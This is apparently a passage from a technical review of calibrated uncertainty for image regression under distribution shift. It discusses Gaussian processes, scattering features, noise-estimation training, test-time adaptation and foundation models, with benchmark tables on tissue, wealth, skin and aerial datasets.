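$$\mu = \mathbf{k}^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v = s^2+\sigma^2-\mathbf{k}^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Here $K$ contains the similarities between training images, $\mathbf{k}$ contains the new image's similarity to each of them, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.

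Suppose the only training image has a value of 2, and that $s^2 = 0.9$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. A new image with the same feature vector gets a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19, so its 90% interval is 1.8 ± 0.7. An image with nothing in common with the first gets a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its interval is 0 ± 1.6. For unfamiliar images, a Gaussian process therefore reverts to the average and spread of the training values, whereas a Gaussian network's variance has no such default.

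The default does not guarantee coverage. In Cells-Tails, the training counts run from 51 to 150, with a mean of about 100 and a standard deviation of about 29. A Gaussian process that treated an image with 20 cells as completely unfamiliar would return an interval from about 53 to 148, which contains none of the counts missing from the training set. Like the selection scores based on feature vectors, the variance misses errors on images whose features resemble those of the training images.

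*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* tested Gaussian-process methods on data without images. They did comparatively well on datasets that required extrapolation, but on the street-side pollution sensor their 95% intervals covered only 71% to 72% of the winter measurements, the lowest coverage of all the methods tested. A likely reason is that their intervals widen for unfamiliar inputs but not when familiar inputs begin to produce different values. Even under extrapolation, a conformal version covered only 32% of cases on a dataset about yachts, although it had the best Winkler score there.

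### Wavelet scattering

Fichera and colleagues' main feature extractor, the wavelet scattering transform, learns nothing from images. A wavelet is a short wave pattern with a fixed width and direction. Sliding it across an image $f$ gives a strong response wherever the image contains detail of that width and direction. The transform takes the absolute value of the response and averages it over the image, and it can repeat the filtering before it averages:

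$$S_1 = \int |f * \psi_1|, \qquad S_2 = \int \big|\,|f * \psi_1| * \psi_2\,\big|$$

The star means sliding the wavelet $\psi$ across the image. Without the absolute value, positive and negative responses would cancel. The first number measures how much fine or coarse detail an image contains, and the second measures how that detail is arranged, such as whether it is clumped or evenly spread. Eight directions and three widths give 24 features of the first kind and 192 of the second for each colour channel.

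Moving the whole image leaves these averages unchanged, and small distortions or a little noise change them only slightly. Because the wavelets are fixed, the features can't overfit the training hospital's images, but they can still change at a new hospital. If a paler stain halves an image's contrast, every wavelet response halves, and so does every feature. The Gaussian process fitted to these features does learn from the training images, so it can overfit them.

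### Results on tissue and wealth

Fichera and colleagues also tested Gaussian processes on features from two families of pretrained networks. They used ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with 3.7 million and 88 million parameters, and DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels, with 22 million and 88 million. They also trained an ensemble of five small ConvNeXt networks end to end. Each test used 1,000 training images and 250 test images, and they repeated it on five random selections.

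The table gives the root mean square error and the negative log-likelihood. Lower is better for both. The first row shows a predictor that ignores the image and returns the mean and standard deviation of the training values.

| Method | Tissue, error in pixels | Tissue, negative log-likelihood | Wealth, error | Wealth, negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image | 635 | 1.33 | 0.90 | 1.54 |
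| Trained ensemble | 475 | 11.00 | 0.63 | 7.77 |
| Scattering | 392 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| ConvNeXt, small | 490 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 513 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2, small | 447 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| DINOv2, large | 447 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Scattering has the lowest error on tissue, and DINOv2 the lowest on wealth. On tissue, the likelihoods of scattering and the large DINOv2 are 0.82 and 0.84, too close to rank because they vary by 0.07 to 0.10 between selections. When Fichera and colleagues used all the training images, the large DINOv2 improved to 0.77 while scattering stayed at 0.82. Network size made little difference. The large ConvNeXt did no better on tissue than a network with a twentieth of its parameters, which is evidence against the idea that the 2023 networks failed because they were too small.

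The ensemble's score of 11.00 is very poor, but simply rescaling its uncertainty estimates could probably fix most of the problem. Fichera and colleagues do not describe adjusting these estimates on validation images, whereas the 2023 benchmark adjusted every method before testing. Judging from the score of the predictor that ignores the image, the training values have a standard deviation of about 700 pixels, so the ensemble's error of 475 pixels is 0.68 standard deviations. Using 0.68 as the uncertainty for every square would have given a score of about 1.03, and using half that would have given about 1.8.

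An experiment on skin lesions compared two uncertainty models that both used scattering features. The Gaussian process had an error of 543 pixels and a negative log-likelihood of 1.34. The ensemble of five small networks had a slightly lower error, 512 pixels, but a much higher negative log-likelihood, 18.6, so fixed features alone did not prevent overconfidence.

The Gaussian process may have done well on tissue partly because its intervals hardly vary in length. When the scattering model was trained on all the training images, the standard deviation of its interval lengths was below 1% of their mean. In the 2023 benchmark, fixed-length intervals also did best on tissue, where the learned variances apparently shrank on the new hospital's images.

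Fichera and colleagues report the best configuration for each kind of feature. This probably favours scattering, because they tried about 24 combinations of scale, rotation and kernel for it but far fewer for the pretrained networks. This matters little on tissue, where the choice of configuration hardly changed the results, but a lot on skin lesions. A developer could not have relied on the training data to choose a good configuration. On skin lesions, more flexible kernels fitted the training images better but the Australian images worse, and the large ConvNeXt had one of the worst training scores but the best test likelihood.

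### Calibration without information

The skin results show that calibration alone can be a poor measure of how useful a predictor is. With 1,000 training images, DINOv2 features gave errors of 730 to 783 pixels, which is 4% to 10% lower than the 815 pixels for the predictor that ignores the image. But their negative log-likelihood was worse, at 1.80 to 1.87 compared with 1.52. Their intervals were a third shorter, and the gain in accuracy was much too small to justify that.

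With all 6,592 training images, DINOv2 moved slightly ahead. In the next table, calibration error is the gap between stated and actual coverage, and lengths are for 95% intervals, in standard deviations of the training values.

| Method | Error in pixels | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image | 817 | 1.50 | 0.03 | 3.92 |
| Scattering | 540 | 1.16 | 0.08 | 1.84 |
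| ConvNeXt, small | 515 | 1.13 | 0.08 | 1.93 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 556 | 1.15 | 0.06 | 2.32 |
| DINOv2, small | 748 | 1.46 | 0.10 | 2.71 |
| DINOv2, large | 687 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 2.50 |

The predictor that uses no information from the lesion is the best calibrated of the six, but its intervals are the same for every patient and nearly 3,000 pixels long, for images of 4,096 pixels. Scattering and ConvNeXt have larger calibration errors, but a dermatologist would learn far more from their intervals.

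With 1,000 training images, scattering's interval lengths varied more between lesions than the large ConvNeXt's, which Fichera and colleagues count as another advantage of scattering. But DINOv2's interval lengths also varied widely in the same test, and its likelihood was worse than that of a constant interval.

None of these figures can be compared with the 2023 coverage figures. The main experiments used a fraction of the training images, and the wealth images were 256 pixels wide instead of 64. The metrics also differ. A negative log-likelihood mixes accuracy with calibration and can't be converted into coverage at 90%. Most importantly, Fichera and colleagues did not test the models on new images from the training hospitals or countries, so a score of 0.82 on tissue from another hospital doesn't show how much calibration the model lost because of the change of hospital.

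### Estimating the noise separately

Yi and Bessa kept the benchmark's ResNet34 but changed how they trained it, because the loss that Gaussian models minimise has a flaw. A network can lower this loss by memorising noisy training values and predicting almost no uncertainty. If the error on a training image is 1 and the predicted variance is 1, the loss is 0.5. If the error falls to 0.1 and the variance to 0.01, the loss falls to −1.8, and it keeps falling without limit as both approach zero.

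Yi and Bessa's cooperative method avoids this by holding a noise estimate fixed while a group of networks learns the value. The estimate comes from a separate network that learns to predict the size of another network's squared errors on each image. Noisy images then count for less when the group is trained. They formed the group either as an ensemble or with pSGLD.

The table gives the coverage (in percent) of 95% intervals after adjustment on validation images, and their average length (in pixels) on the test images. In "joint" training, each network learns the value and the noise together, with a modified loss that reduces the flaw. In evidential regression, another alternative, one network predicts a distribution over possible means and variances.

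| Method | Skin, coverage | Skin, length | Aerial, coverage | Aerial, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential regression | 83.8 | 748 | 76.9 | 1,030 |
| Ensemble, joint | 83.7 | 728 | 85.5 | 1,486 |
| Ensemble, cooperative | 86.1 | 934 | 90.2 | 1,569 |
| pSGLD, joint | 86.3 | 917 | 67.2 | 1,562 |
| pSGLD, cooperative | 85.6 | 886 | 90.2 | 1,511 |

On aerial images, the cooperative ensemble reduces the share of misses from 14.5% to 9.8%, still about twice the intended 5%. Its intervals are only 6% longer even though its prediction error is 26% larger, so it seems to be better at giving long intervals to the images that need them. On skin lesions, coverage rises by 2.4 percentage points, with intervals 28% longer. These improvements are modest, and the study didn't include the tissue dataset, where learned variances had failed most clearly.

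An ensemble trained with the original Gaussian loss had 94.7% coverage on the aerial images, almost exactly on target. But its intervals averaged 2,374 pixels, or 58% of each square, and its error was 59% larger than that of the joint ensemble in the table.

Yi and Bessa show that the method's noise estimate includes the first network's own mistakes. If $s^2$ is the true noise variance and $b$ is the error in the predicted mean, the variance network learns $s^2 + b^2$. It learns this from training images, so the estimate doesn't include the larger mistakes that the model will make in West Tyrol, and the group's disagreement has to account for those. It is also unclear how well the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because the paper's main text reports that both rise on shifted images, while its appendix reports that the noise estimate stays stable.

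### Adapting a network to unlabelled images

Another approach, test-time adaptation, changes the features after training. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024) adjust a trained network so that its features on new, unlabelled images have the same means and variances as its features on the training images. They update only the network's scaling and shifting steps.

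Methods built for classification often align every feature, which can fail in regression. In a network trained to read house numbers, only 353 of 2,048 features varied at all, and they varied in just 14 independent directions. Adachi and colleagues therefore align only the directions in which training features vary most. If the training variance in direction $d$ is $\lambda_d$, and the new images have mean $m_d$ and variance $v_d$ there, the network minimises

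$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_d a_d\left(\frac{m_d^2+\lambda_d}{v_d}+\frac{m_d^2+v_d}{\lambda_d}-2\right)$$

The weight $a_d$ is larger for directions that affect the prediction more. Each term is zero when the means and variances match. A term becomes very large when $\lambda_d$ is close to zero, which is why aligning unused features makes training unstable.

The method can greatly improve predictions on severely corrupted images. When Adachi and colleagues added strong noise to photographs of faces, a model's age estimates became much worse than guessing the average age, with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of −2.5. Adaptation raised it to 0.58. For a model trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, the gain was smaller, from 0.41 to 0.51.

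Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression*, also control how far the new features stray outside those directions. In their experiments, $R^2$ averaged 0.62 over 13 kinds of corruption, compared with 0.58 for the earlier method. The "calibration" in their title refers to matching feature statistics. Both studies measured only point errors, not prediction intervals.

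Smaller errors should raise coverage, but perhaps not by much. On the digits, the root mean square error fell by 9%. If the errors were bell-shaped, that would raise the coverage of a fixed interval from 70% to about 75%. Interval lengths set with the original network may also not suit the adapted one, because its errors are different.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that close alignment keeps the average prediction near its old value. This is good for noisy photographs of the same people but harmful under label shift. On the benchmark's heart images, a network that kept the same average prediction would underestimate the larger ventricles in the test set.

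### Foundation models and stated ranges

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of data for use in many tasks. Few tests measure their calibration on image-based regression under shift. The closest evidence comes from *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification*, which predicts forest biomass from the features of a geospatial foundation model. Attentive neural processes, which base each prediction on nearby measurements, gave calibrated intervals. Widely used baselines gave intervals that should have had 68% coverage but had only 30% to 45%. As with skin lesions, good features still needed a suitable uncertainty model.

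Tests on other tasks give little reason to expect that pretraining solves the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared geospatial foundation models on classification and on outlining objects. Models that performed almost equally well on clean images lost accuracy and calibration under shift, and their ranking changed. The best model on familiar images may therefore not be the best one for a new region.

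In medicine, *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that conformal prediction sets reached their target coverage in every case, but these results are for classification and don't involve a deliberate change of hospital. On retinal images, RETFound-MAE had the lowest calibration error but a worse likelihood than BioMedCLIP. Similarly, the predictor that ignored the skin images was well calibrated but uninformative.

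For galaxy redshifts, Dey and Speagle found that tabular foundation models given 1,000 example galaxies matched or beat specialised methods trained on more than 40,000. They suggest including a small representative sample among the examples to reduce selection bias. These models use catalogue measurements, so the result doesn't show that an image model would adapt as easily.

General vision-language models can state a range in words. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to count objects in 13 difficult photographs, such as a flock of 250 to 280 birds, and to give 95% intervals. They repeated the test with noise, blur and compression. In most cases, fewer than 25% of the intervals contained the true count. With 13 images, that is at most three intervals, so the exact rate is very uncertain but clearly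 far below 95%. The models are several generations old.

Newer models were still overconfident in a test without images. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on forecasting questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained the true value 79.1% of the time, and calibration was much worse for very large or very small quantities.
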